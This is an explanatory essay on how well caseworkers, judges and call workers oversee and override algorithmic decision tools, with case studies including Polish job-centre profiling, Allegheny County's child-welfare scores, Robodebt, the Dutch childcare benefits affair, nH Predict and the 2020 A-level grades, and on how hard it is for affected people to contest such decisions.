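Here *p* is the probability that the output is wrong, *w* is the time it takes to write up an override, *O* is the trouble he gets into if he overrides an output that was right, and *F* is the trouble he gets into if he follows one that was wrong. If *F* is equivalent to 30 minutes of his time, the other costs have these effects:

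| Trouble from a mistaken override | Time to write up an override | How sure he must be that the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | None | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 75% |
| 120 minutes | None | 80% |
| 120 minutes | 15 minutes | 90% |

In the last row, he would follow an output he thought was 85% likely to be wrong. If wrongful refusals rarely come to light, following a wrong output might take up only 10 minutes of his time on average. He would then lose time by overriding even when he was certain the output was wrong, because writing up the override takes 15 minutes.

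Real caseworkers also care about claimants, and many would spend 15 minutes to spare someone a wrongful refusal. But in a data-labeling experiment, Beck and colleagues found that people accepted more wrong outputs when correcting them took extra work.

Asking for written reasons also discourages careless overrides and leaves a record for someone to check. An office could keep the record and remove the imbalance by asking for reasons whether employees accept or override the output. This would reduce the 90% in the last row to 80%, but it would take a lot of staff time.

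Targets can also penalize employees for taking the time to check a system's output. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' tax records with the income they had reported and sent debt notices. Staff were responsible for reviewing the notices, but the EDPS recounts that many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

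### Why Polish counsellors rarely said no

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. About 30% went into the third profile, for those facing the most serious difficulties. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, job centres had little to offer them in practice.

Counsellors had the final say but changed only 0.58% of profiles, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. With an average caseload of 234 unemployed people, that would be between one and two changes per counsellor. 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one profile. In a later count, the share of changed profiles was higher but still below 4%.

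The software required a typed justification and displayed a warning that it registered all changes, which the ministry could inspect. Counsellors were also short of time, as the average profiling interview took 5.2 minutes in December 2014. According to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

A low override rate would be reasonable if the classifications were good, but these were questionable. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) found in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model. The designers had also fitted the formula to their prior assumptions instead of the results of their analysis. The ministry wanted about 60% of people in the second profile and 20% in each of the others, and adjusted the scoring to get close to those shares.

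#### Disagreement that the statistics missed

Counsellors could also influence a profile without overriding it. For 16 of the system's 24 questions, they entered the answer by choosing from a list the unemployed person couldn't see. The list of obstacles to finding work had 22 options, but homelessness wasn't one of them. One counsellor said she would tick "too much competition" if a person's main problem was having no registered address. Another approach was to make sure a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

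Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, and that some worked around it instead. Working around it by choosing a different answer is quicker than justifying an override and isn't recorded as one. But the official figures then overstate how often staff agree with the algorithm, so the ministry learns less about what is wrong with the system.

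Such discretion doesn't always help the person concerned. Putting a homeless man in the third profile could cut him off from most programmes. The ministry's guidance also allowed counsellors to change a profile if they sensed a mismatch between someone's attitude and answers, which encouraged them to act on suspicion.

### How often other employees depart from the system

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a system that estimated people's chances of finding work and sorted them into three groups. Counsellors were supposed to make the final decision. The data protection authority blocked the system in 2020, before its planned nationwide launch, so there is no data on how often counsellors would override it in normal national use.

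Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out that unemployed people in both the Polish and the Austrian systems had no right to question or appeal their profile. That made an employee's willingness to override it especially important.

Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of further domestic violence against people who report it. The EDPS cites an external audit which found that officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. This figure alone doesn't show whether officers were using their own judgment. It also applies to the version used before Spain introduced a revised one, VioGén 2, in January 2025.

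American judges have been much less consistent in following risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes research that found the scores reduced the number of people held in jail far less than supporters expected, or not at all, largely because judges varied so widely in how closely they followed the recommendations. Supporters had expected a large and lasting fall. Researchers have studied Kentucky, among other states.

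De-Arteaga and her co-authors studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers often overrode the system even though doing so sometimes required a supervisor's approval.

| System | What an employee can do | How often employees departed |
|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Change a profile, with a typed justification | 0.58% of all profiles |
| Austria's AMS | Make the final decision, as planned | No rate from national use |
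| VioGén, earlier version | Depart from the recommended risk level | About 5% of cases |
| Pretrial scores in the US | Depart from the recommendation as a judge | Varied widely between judges |
| Allegheny County hotline | Decline to investigate a high-risk case, with a supervisor's approval | 34% of cases marked for mandatory investigation |

The Allegheny figure covers only the highest-risk cases, while the Polish one covers everybody, so they aren't directly comparable. But the difference in rates is enormous, and needing a supervisor's approval is arguably a bigger obstacle than typing a reason, so paperwork can't be the whole explanation. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) identifies four kinds of influence on whether frontline staff effectively oversee a system: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. For instance, judges have more independence than job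 counsellors, and the Allegheny call workers had better information.

### Call workers who were given the wrong scores

Allegheny County's call workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used county records to score each report's risk from 1 to 20. If a child had a score of 18 or more for the risk of being removed from home, the tool marked the report for "mandatory" investigation. A worker could still decide against investigating if a supervisor agreed.

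The county later found that some of the tool's database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so workers had been seeing scores based on incorrect information. Most of these scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and her co-authors recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions in a dataset of 11,802 reports.

The workers investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those the tool had marked by mistake. They also partly corrected for scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with around 30% of the others.

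Their extra concern about the underestimated cases seems to have been justified. After investigation, social workers accepted more than half of those cases for services, compared with 15% of the other cases in the same range.

The workers were less successful when scores were too high. Except in the highest range, they investigated overestimated cases about as often as cases with correct scores. More than half of the families whose cases were marked as mandatory by mistake still faced an investigation. Some of those investigations may have been worthwhile, because a child whose score should have been lower could still have been unsafe.

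#### What let the workers make better decisions

The workers had heard or read the details of the call, and they could open the county's records, which still had the correct information about a family's history when the tool had counted it as zero. They had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to interpret the records. De-Arteaga and her colleagues point out that people hired later might not do as well.

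The tool showed only a score, without an explanation or the facts behind it. If it had shown those facts, workers might have found the fault. But they might also have relied on the facts displayed and stopped opening the original records.

Workers could have produced these results without noticing that any particular score was wrong. A worker who hears that a toddler is alone every night will probably investigate whatever the score is. Her decision will then fit the correct score better than the faulty one because she used other evidence. Using that evidence still protects the child, although it leaves the fault in the tool.

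Limited capacity may also have made it easier for workers to disagree with the tool. The county investigated about 45% of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because that was as many as it could handle. Declining a doubtful case therefore left more time for another. Workers would have less reason to decline cases if their agency had a target for the number of high-risk cases it investigates.

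Call workers with the tool also seem to have chosen better cases to investigate overall. The share of investigated reports that led to neither new services nor a link with an existing case fell from 63% to 56%. The two figures cover different periods, so other changes could have contributed, but the drop suggests that workers benefited from the scores without following them blindly.

### Following advice that fits a stereotype

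Employees may be more willing to question an output about one person than the same output about another. In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments on *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype.

In one study, participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some thought the prediction came from an algorithm, while others thought it came from a human expert. The researchers defined automation bias as following the algorithm more than the expert, and found no evidence of it. People could still have followed both too readily, so this result is compatible with experiments in which pilots followed a computer despite contrary evidence.

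The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background and gave the same result. People were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human made no significant difference.

The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants could have differed from the earlier participants in other ways, and nobody ran the same test on them before the scandal.

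*'Just like I thought'*, an experiment on Dutch police officers with a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system, found that officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgment. Explanations had no effect on their trust. Good intuition could therefore help an officer reject a bad recommendation, but prejudice could also lead an officer to reject a fair one.

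### When overrides widen racial gaps

Making overrides easier can lead to less fair decisions if employees override outputs according to their own biases. De-Arteaga and her co-authors cite a 2019 working paper in which Alex Albright found that racial gaps in detention grew after Kentucky judges began using risk scores in bail decisions. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones. Judges in counties with larger white populations also followed the recommendations more closely.

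This difference between counties can widen the gap even if every judge treats black and white defendants alike. Suppose a system recommends releasing 140 white and 60 black defendants in two counties. Judges in County A, where most defendants are white, follow 90% of these recommendations, while judges in County B follow 60%.

| | Released in County A | Released in County B | Total released |
|---|---|---|---|
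| White defendants | 81 of 90 | 30 of 50 | 111 of 140 (79%) |
| Black defendants | 9 of 10 | 30 of 50 | 39 of 60 (65%) |

Black defendants were 14 percentage points less likely to be released than white defendants, even though the judges within each county treated the two groups the same. Reviewing one judge at a time would not reveal this gap.

Overrides don't always widen racial disparities. In Allegheny County, call workers investigated slightly fewer reports about black children and slightly more about white children after the tool arrived. De-Arteaga and her co-authors found that the tool did not significantly change racial disparities. The county's workers did similar jobs for a single agency, while Kentucky's judges worked in different courts, so differences between decision makers may have mattered less in Allegheny County.

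Preventing overrides wouldn't necessarily make decisions fair either, because the system itself can be biased. According to AlgorithmWatch, Poland's Supreme Audit Office found that the Polish system scored women and men differently for the same circumstances. It also found that single mothers, disabled people and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in the third profile. A counsellor could correct such a result only by using discretion, which another counsellor might have used to make it worse.

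### Who gets the blame when the system fails

An organisation can discourage employees from overriding a system and still blame them when it fails. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In Elish's comparison, an operator who had limited control over the technology takes the blame for an accident, which protects the technology's reputation.

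One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice disrupted the plane's speed readings and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to take over, and they failed to recover from a stall. They made mistakes, but the EDPS notes that they also lacked adequate training to fly manually in such conditions. Attributing the crash to pilot error alone would leave those problems in place for the next crew.

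Elish's idea still allows for an operator and a company to share the blame. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. American investigators found that her distraction kept her from reacting in time, and that Uber had done too little to make sure its safety drivers were paying attention.

Following a system from day to day can be a sensible way for employees to avoid blame, even though they may be blamed if it causes a scandal, because most wrong outputs don't lead to disaster. If a benefits caseworker wrongly refuses a claim because of a flag, probably nobody will notice, and if somebody does, he can say that he followed the procedure. But if an unusual failure reaches the newspapers, the organisation may point out that he had the power to override the system.

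### Whether human oversight protects bad systems

The legal and policy scholar Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight often make this problem worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that the policies still reassure the public, which lets governments keep using flawed algorithms and lets agencies and their suppliers avoid accountability for the harm.

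Poland's system fits this argument well. The government presented it as advice to counsellors, who almost never changed the result. Allegheny County fits less well, because call workers there partly compensated for faulty scores. But they still investigated most of the families the tool had marked by mistake, so an agency couldn't cite them to justify leaving a known fault in place.

Green would replace the general requirement for human oversight with a two-stage process. First, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight would work. A democratic body would then have to review and approve both before the agency could adopt the system. This would put the burden on the agency instead of on a caseworker who has five minutes per case.

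The history of the Polish system suggests that a review like Green's would need to cover important later changes as well as the original design. The labour ministry had designed most of the scoring before parliament passed the law that introduced profiling. Afterwards, in 2015, it quietly changed the intended shares of unemployed people in the three profiles from 20%, 60% and 20% to 15%, 70% and 15%. The ministry estimated that this would affect how more than a tenth of them were classified.

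Under Green's proposal, employees would still make some decisions, since reviewers can't foresee every unusual case. The EU's AI Act also requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Agencies therefore have to work out how to make this oversight effective, even if Green is right that it shouldn't be the main protection.

### Making it easier to intervene

Sterz and colleagues set out conditions for effective oversight, which include good intentions. The EDPS builds on these, adding that an organisation has to give staff enough time and make sure they don't fear punishment for overriding the system. It also recommends training staff on real examples of the system's failures, so they know what to look for.

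It is hard to train employees to have good intentions if their employer's goals conflict with those intentions. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from one that wasn't. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A manager who wants staff to correct unfair outputs would have to show them that doing so is part of the job.

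A second reviewer can help if the two people work independently. If each has a 70% chance of catching an error and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will catch 91% of errors. If the second person sees the first person's decision and just agrees with it, the pair will still catch only 70%. In the simulator experiments, two-person crews missed as many failures as individuals did, which suggests that adding a colleague isn't enough.

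Some airport scanners occasionally insert a fictional weapon into an X-ray image to keep screeners alert, then show them whether they caught it. A benefits office could do something similar by putting false flags on practice files instead of real claims. This would also give caseworkers experience of disagreeing with the system without being punished for it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor wants regular outside audits of how far staff depend on a system. To learn how overriding affects staff, auditors could compare how long they spend on accepted and overridden outputs, and what happens to those who accept a wrong output or override a correct one. An office could also test its own rules by letting staff at randomly chosen branches override without a written justification for six months, and having independent reviewers check a sample of decisions from every branch. If the extra overrides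 were mostly correct, the requirement to write a justification had been discouraging good decisions. If they were mostly wrong, or affected one group of claimants more heavily, the office would have a good reason to keep the requirement.

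## What it takes for an affected person to contest a decision

When an operator follows a wrong output, the job of correcting it falls to the affected person, who usually has less time, money and information than the organisation. To challenge both the decision and the system behind it, she has to do five things:

1. Find out that someone has made a decision about her and that a system shaped it.
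2. Learn the grounds for the decision.
3. Obtain evidence against those grounds.
4. Find a forum, meaning a person or body with the power to change the decision.
5. Keep going until the forum rules, while living with the decision in the meantime.

People drop out at every step, so a process can lose nearly everyone even if no single step looks very hard. If 60% of wrongly refused people got through each of five steps, only about 8% (0.6⁵) would reach a ruling. If everyone got through one of those steps, that would rise to about 13%.

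Some challenges don't require everything on the list. The Universal Credit claimant could win an appeal without knowing that a model had flagged her, but she would have to know that to challenge the model.

### How Robodebt created debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme made it especially hard to obtain contrary evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, examined the scheme's attempts to recover supposed overpayments going back to the 2010–11 financial year. The scheme began in 2015 and relied heavily on *income averaging*, which took the tax office's figure for a person's earnings over a long period, often a year, and divided it evenly across the fortnights. But benefits depended on what the person earned each fortnight.

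Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefit, earning nothing. Averaging spreads her A$26,000 evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. Under simplified rules, her benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar she earns above A$100 in that fortnight.

| Each fortnight on benefit | What happened | After averaging |
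|---|---|---|
| Earnings | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Overpayment | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, she appears to owe A$5,850, but the debt never existed. She reported her income correctly, and the tax office had the right total.

Averaging would work for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The Conversation's *Why robodebt’s use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, by an expert who wrote a report for the Royal Commission, explains that steady earnings are unlikely for people who don't work standard full-time hours. Averaging is a particular problem for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. Many people claim benefits because their earnings have stopped or fallen, so averaging was poorly suited to the group the scheme applied it to.

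### Disproving the debt

To contest a debt under Robodebt, Australia's automated welfare debt scheme, people had to show when they had earned their income. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how they had to find payslips and bank statements from several years earlier, although the department had the power to demand these records itself. The department also gave people few ways to find out why it thought they owed money. Someone who had thrown away their payslips, or whose old employer had closed, could be unable to prove that a debt was wrong even when it was.

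Some people appealed their debts and won. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department didn't appeal these rulings, but it continued the scheme. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients could not easily learn of them.

In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, but the government reduced it to zero before the court could rule on the method. Everyone else had to wait for a later case, brought by Deanna Amato, in which the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was invalid. An agency can protect a faulty system for a long time by giving in to the few people who persist.

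Public criticism didn't stop Robodebt quickly either. *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, notes that criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government continued the scheme until November 2019.

### The Royal Commission and compensation

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023. Prime Minister Albanese's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quotes the commission's description of Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". In the report's preface, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes wrote that she had expected to learn how such an unreliable method became part of a government scheme. She was startled by "the myriad of other ways in which it failed the public interest".

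The New Daily (2023) reported that the government had wrongfully recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. The inquiry heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was legal.

Refunds began in 2020, but compensation took much longer. The first class action settlement, in 2021, paid interest to some of the people affected, and its A$112 million included legal costs (Human Rights Law Centre, *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*). SBS points out that the settlement did not take account of what the Royal Commission later uncovered.

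The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, and the two sides agreed to a new settlement. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the Federal Court approved the settlement, which adds A$475 million in compensation, on 23 June 2026. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which works out at an average of A$3,800 each.

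Even to receive compensation, people had to register by 6 March 2026, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). The number who registered is about a third of the 381,000, although the two figures may not cover exactly the same people.

### Dutch parents who could not learn why

Robodebt recipients at least knew the dispute was about their income. In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, many parents couldn't find out what they had supposedly done wrong.

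From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system didn't show why a score was high, so they couldn't explain the selection to parents. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. Parents sent in documents again and again without learning which one was missing, so they had to prove every fact in their applications rather than only the one in dispute.

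Parents could also come under suspicion without an individual score from the risk model. In one of the best-known cases, the authority stopped payments to about 300 families in 2014 because they all used a childminding agency that its fraud team was investigating.

The repayment rules caused much of the financial damage. Until October 2019, the tax authority and the highest administrative court treated a year's benefit as all or nothing. Suppose a family's childcare costs €12,000, of which the benefit covers €10,000, and the family can prove it paid only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. Under proportional repayment, the family would have to repay about €167, but as the authority applied the rules, it had to repay all €10,000.

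The model affected which families were scrutinized, and the rule set how much a small mistake would cost them. If the authority had chosen families by lottery, the rule would still have ruined some of them. With proportional repayments, a biased model would still have been discriminatory, but most families who had made small mistakes could have afforded to correct them.

The rule also explains why going to court wasn't enough for parents. For years, judges upheld the harsh interpretation, and an explanation of the risk score wouldn't have changed that. A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020 that lawmakers and judges shared the blame with the tax authority, and the government resigned the following month.

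### How few Americans appeal a refusal

American health insurance has unusually good figures on how many people drop out of the process of contesting a decision. The figures cover all kinds of refusals and don't separate out those in which an algorithm played a part.

*Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, covers plans that people buy for themselves on the federal website. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) covers Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide public health cover, mainly for people over 65. *Prior authorisation* means getting the insurer's approval before treatment. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), by the inspector general of the US health department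 (HHS OIG), covers admissions to skilled nursing facilities in more detail. Many people recover in these facilities after hospital. Healthcare Dive, a trade news site, gives the inspector general's figures for two other kinds of care.

| What the insurer refused | Share of refusals appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Marketplace claims for treatment already given | 0.3% | 34–37% |
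| Medicare Advantage prior authorisations | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Admission to a long-term care hospital | About a third | 36% |
| Admission to inpatient rehabilitation | About a third | 43% |
| Admission to a skilled nursing facility | 18% | 95% |

The first row has a range because KFF reports that insurers upheld 66% of appealed refusals, while its raw counts give 63%. The second row includes partial successes.

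Marketplace insurers refused about 85 million claims and received at least 262,982 appeals. That appeal rate is very low, but many of the refusals may have given people no reason to appeal. A quarter of the reasons insurers gave were administrative, a category that includes duplicate claims, and only 5% concerned whether care was medically necessary.

Many people also weren't sure where they could appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey, 51% of consumers weren't sure whether they had a legal right to take a dispute to a government agency or independent medical expert, and 40% believed they did. When marketplace insurers rejected an appeal, only about 4% of cases went on to outside review.

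Rules can remove the need to request a further review. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own refusal of care on appeal, it has to send the case to an independent reviewer automatically, even if the patient is too ill to file another form.

### Why successful appeals don't give the error rate

Insurers overturned 95% of the appealed refusals for skilled nursing. The share of all such refusals that were wrong may be lower, because most people didn't appeal and those who did may have had unusually strong cases.

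Suppose, for the moment, that every successful appeal corrects an error and every unsuccessful one confirms a correct refusal. The overall error rate is then

*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *u*

Here *a* is the share of refusals that people appeal, *s* is the share of appeals that succeed, and *u* is the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. The appeals data give *a* and *s*, but not *u*. For every 1,000 skilled nursing refusals, people appeal 180 and win 171, and nobody has tested the other 820.

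| Share of unappealed refusals that were wrong | Wrong refusals per 1,000 | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 171 | 17.1% |
| 25% | 376 | 37.6% |
| 50% | 581 | 58.1% |
| 95% | 950 | 95.0% |
| 100% | 991 | 99.1% |

Even the lowest figure is bad, because it means insurers wrongly refused at least one in six. HHS OIG was suitably careful in concluding that insurers had initially refused some patients care they needed and that the unappealed refusals were a cause for concern.

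Unappealed refusals could well be sounder on average than appealed ones, because a doctor who thinks a refusal is plainly wrong is more likely to help the patient fight it. But a patient who is confused, poor or very ill may not appeal, however strong her case is.

A refusal that is overturned on appeal was not necessarily an error when the insurer made it. KFF notes that the first request may have lacked documents that the patient's doctor sent later. An appeal can also fail even when the patient is right, particularly when the insurer reviews its own decision.

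Checking a random sample of all refusals avoids the problem of who chooses to appeal. The inspector general did this in an earlier report, from 2022. Reviewers examined a sample of Medicare Advantage prior authorisation refusals from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% met Medicare's coverage rules, so the insurers should probably have approved them. In the same year, insurers overturned more than 80% of the refusals that people appealed. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but the gap is too large to treat the success rate on appeal as the error rate for all refusals.

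### The lawsuit over nH Predict

Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth, his insurer, covered his rehabilitation for about 19 days, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is now the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action over nH Predict, a tool made by UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. The tool compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

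The plaintiffs' complaint over nH Predict alleges that about 90% of appealed refusals were overturned but only about 0.2% of patients appealed. If both figures are right, then out of 10,000 refusals, 20 people would appeal and 18 would win. News stories and social media posts often report the 90% figure as nH Predict's error rate, but it doesn't measure how many of the other 9,980 refusals were wrong.

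The inspector general found that insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's skilled nursing refusals that were appealed. This is serious evidence about naviHealth's decisions, but it concerns requests for admission, whereas Lokken's case is about when the insurer stopped paying for a stay. The inspector general also didn't test nH Predict.

The case has moved slowly, and no court has decided whether the tool made the decisions. In its *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the US District Court for the District of Minnesota excused the plaintiffs from completing the usual appeals before suing because it found that doing so would have been futile. It also dismissed most of their claims because federal Medicare law overrides state law. The surviving claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith, rest on UnitedHealth documents that said "clinical services staff" and "physicians"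 would make decisions about insurance claims.

The plaintiffs' case could therefore depend on whether UnitedHealth kept this promise and doctors really made the decisions, rather than on how good nH Predict's estimates were. UnitedHealth denies that it uses the tool to decide coverage.

The District Court's *Order* (2026), issued in March, gave the plaintiffs part of what they needed to learn the grounds for the decisions. UnitedHealth has to disclose how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' decisions. It must also hand over documents on how it evaluated and paid the staff who recommended care. These documents matter because, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, naviHealth set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the tool's estimates, and staff who missed it risked discipline. But UnitedHealth doesn't have to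 disclose the tool's data, rules or source code, so the plaintiffs may not be able to recalculate any patient's estimate.

In May, Elkins (2026) told the parties in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's injury. The plaintiffs had until the end of 2026 to ask the court to let them represent everyone affected. These dates may slip. At a hearing on 1 September, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) allowed UnitedHealth to change its answer to the complaint and asked both sides to propose extensions to other deadlines.

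### Exam grades withdrawn in four days

In England, a much larger group of people overturned an algorithm's results in less than a week. The government had cancelled the 2020 A-level exams, which largely decide university places, because of the pandemic. Teachers submitted the grade they thought each student would have achieved and ranked the students in each subject. The exams regulator, Ofqual, then set grades using a model that relied heavily on those rankings and on each school's past results. A strong student at a school that had rarely produced top grades could be denied a top grade because of how earlier students had done.

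Students received their results on 13 August, and nearly 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. After protests, the government decided on 17 August to give each student the higher of the teacher's estimate and the model's grade.

This came from public pressure and had little to do with the formal appeals process. Students couldn't appeal directly and had to rely on their schools. On the Saturday after results day, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams, then withdrew them within hours.

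Robodebt affected hundreds of thousands of people too, and its critics were also vocal, so large numbers and publicity don't fully explain the difference.

| | A-level grades | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
| How people found out | Nearly everyone on one morning | Separate notices over several years |
| Contrary evidence | A teacher's grade already on file | Old payslips that each person had to find |
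| What giving in would cost | More top grades and crowded universities | Refunds of more than A$750 million |
| Time until withdrawal | Four days | About four years from the pilot |

The teachers' grades were probably the students' most important advantage. Every student had them as evidence without having to gather anything, and ministers could adopt them as a replacement the same day. The Australian government had no such replacement, so it would have had to investigate each person's fortnightly earnings or drop the debts.

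Getting their results at the same time also helped students, because they could compare them with friends' and see that the problem was widespread. By contrast, when the Post Office accused sub-postmasters over shortfalls in its Horizon accounting system, it told many of them that nobody else was having trouble. Students also needed university places within weeks, so ministers couldn't wait for the anger to pass. It must also have helped that nobody suspected the students of cheating, whereas officials did suspect people on benefits.

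The protest removed a method that people found unfair, but it didn't prove that the teachers' grades were accurate. About 38% of the final grades were A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019, and students are unlikely to have improved that much in a year. Nobody can know what each student would have scored in an exam, so the protest couldn't show how many individual grades were wrong.

### Whether people object more to a machine

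Experiments on related attitudes give no simple answer to whether people fight harder when a machine has decided against them, though the students' anger might suggest that they do.

People often find a machine's decision less fair than a person's. Newman, Fast and Harmon found this for decisions about employees in *When Eliminating Bias Isn't Fair* (2020). People judged the algorithm's decisions less fair partly because they thought it reduced them to numbers and ignored the context.

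People may be less angry at a machine than at a person who makes the same decision. In *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage Than Human Discrimination* (2022), Bigman and colleagues gave participants descriptions of hiring decisions that discriminated against women. When an algorithm rather than a person had made them, participants were less outraged, saw less prejudice behind the decisions, and were less likely to hold the company responsible. A rejected applicant who reacts this way might not complain.

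These experiments measured opinions about fairness and blame, which could push people in opposite directions when they decide whether to appeal. Most participants were also judging someone else's case or an imaginary one, so they didn't have to search for payslips or pay for a nursing home while they waited.

Whether people appeal may also depend on who will hear the appeal. *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms*, by Yalcin and colleagues, found that people trusted human judges more than algorithmic ones and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide the case, even though they recognised an algorithm would be cheaper and faster. In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a quick result and a chance to take part. An agency that automated its appeals process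 to save time might therefore receive fewer appeals.

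## The law: who must prove the computer wrong

When someone disputes a computer's output in court, the law determines whether that person must prove it wrong or the organisation relying on it must prove it right. This matters most when only the organisation has the computer's records.

Courts often use a *rebuttable presumption*, which is something they accept as true until somebody produces evidence against it. For example, a court may presume that a correctly addressed letter arrived a day or two after someone posted it. The recipient can rebut this by showing there was a postal strike that week. This presumption saves time because most letters do arrive, but a presumption is fair only if the person who has to rebut it can get the evidence.

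### How English courts came to trust computers

In England and Wales, the burden of proof used to fall on whoever relied on the computer. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reprints the old rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. A court could not accept a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact unless that party showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly or any fault had not affected the document.

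In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises the government on reforming the law, was reviewing this rule. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office's head of criminal law wrote to the Commission, calling the rule "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and suggesting a presumption that the machine was working. The official also pointed out that the Post Office might need its computerised accounts to prosecute subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most local branches.

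The Law Commission recommended repealing section 69 in 1997. It argued that most computer errors were either obvious or came from mistakes in the data people entered, which section 69 did nothing to prevent. It also thought that anyone relying on a document from somebody else's computer would find the rule hard to satisfy. Parliament repealed section 69 with effect from 2000, and the courts returned to an older presumption that mechanical instruments, such as speedometers, are working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

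Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer and longtime campaigner for subpostmasters, says Parliament repealed the rule partly because the Post Office asked it to. The letter shows that the Post Office asked, but not how much the request influenced Parliament.

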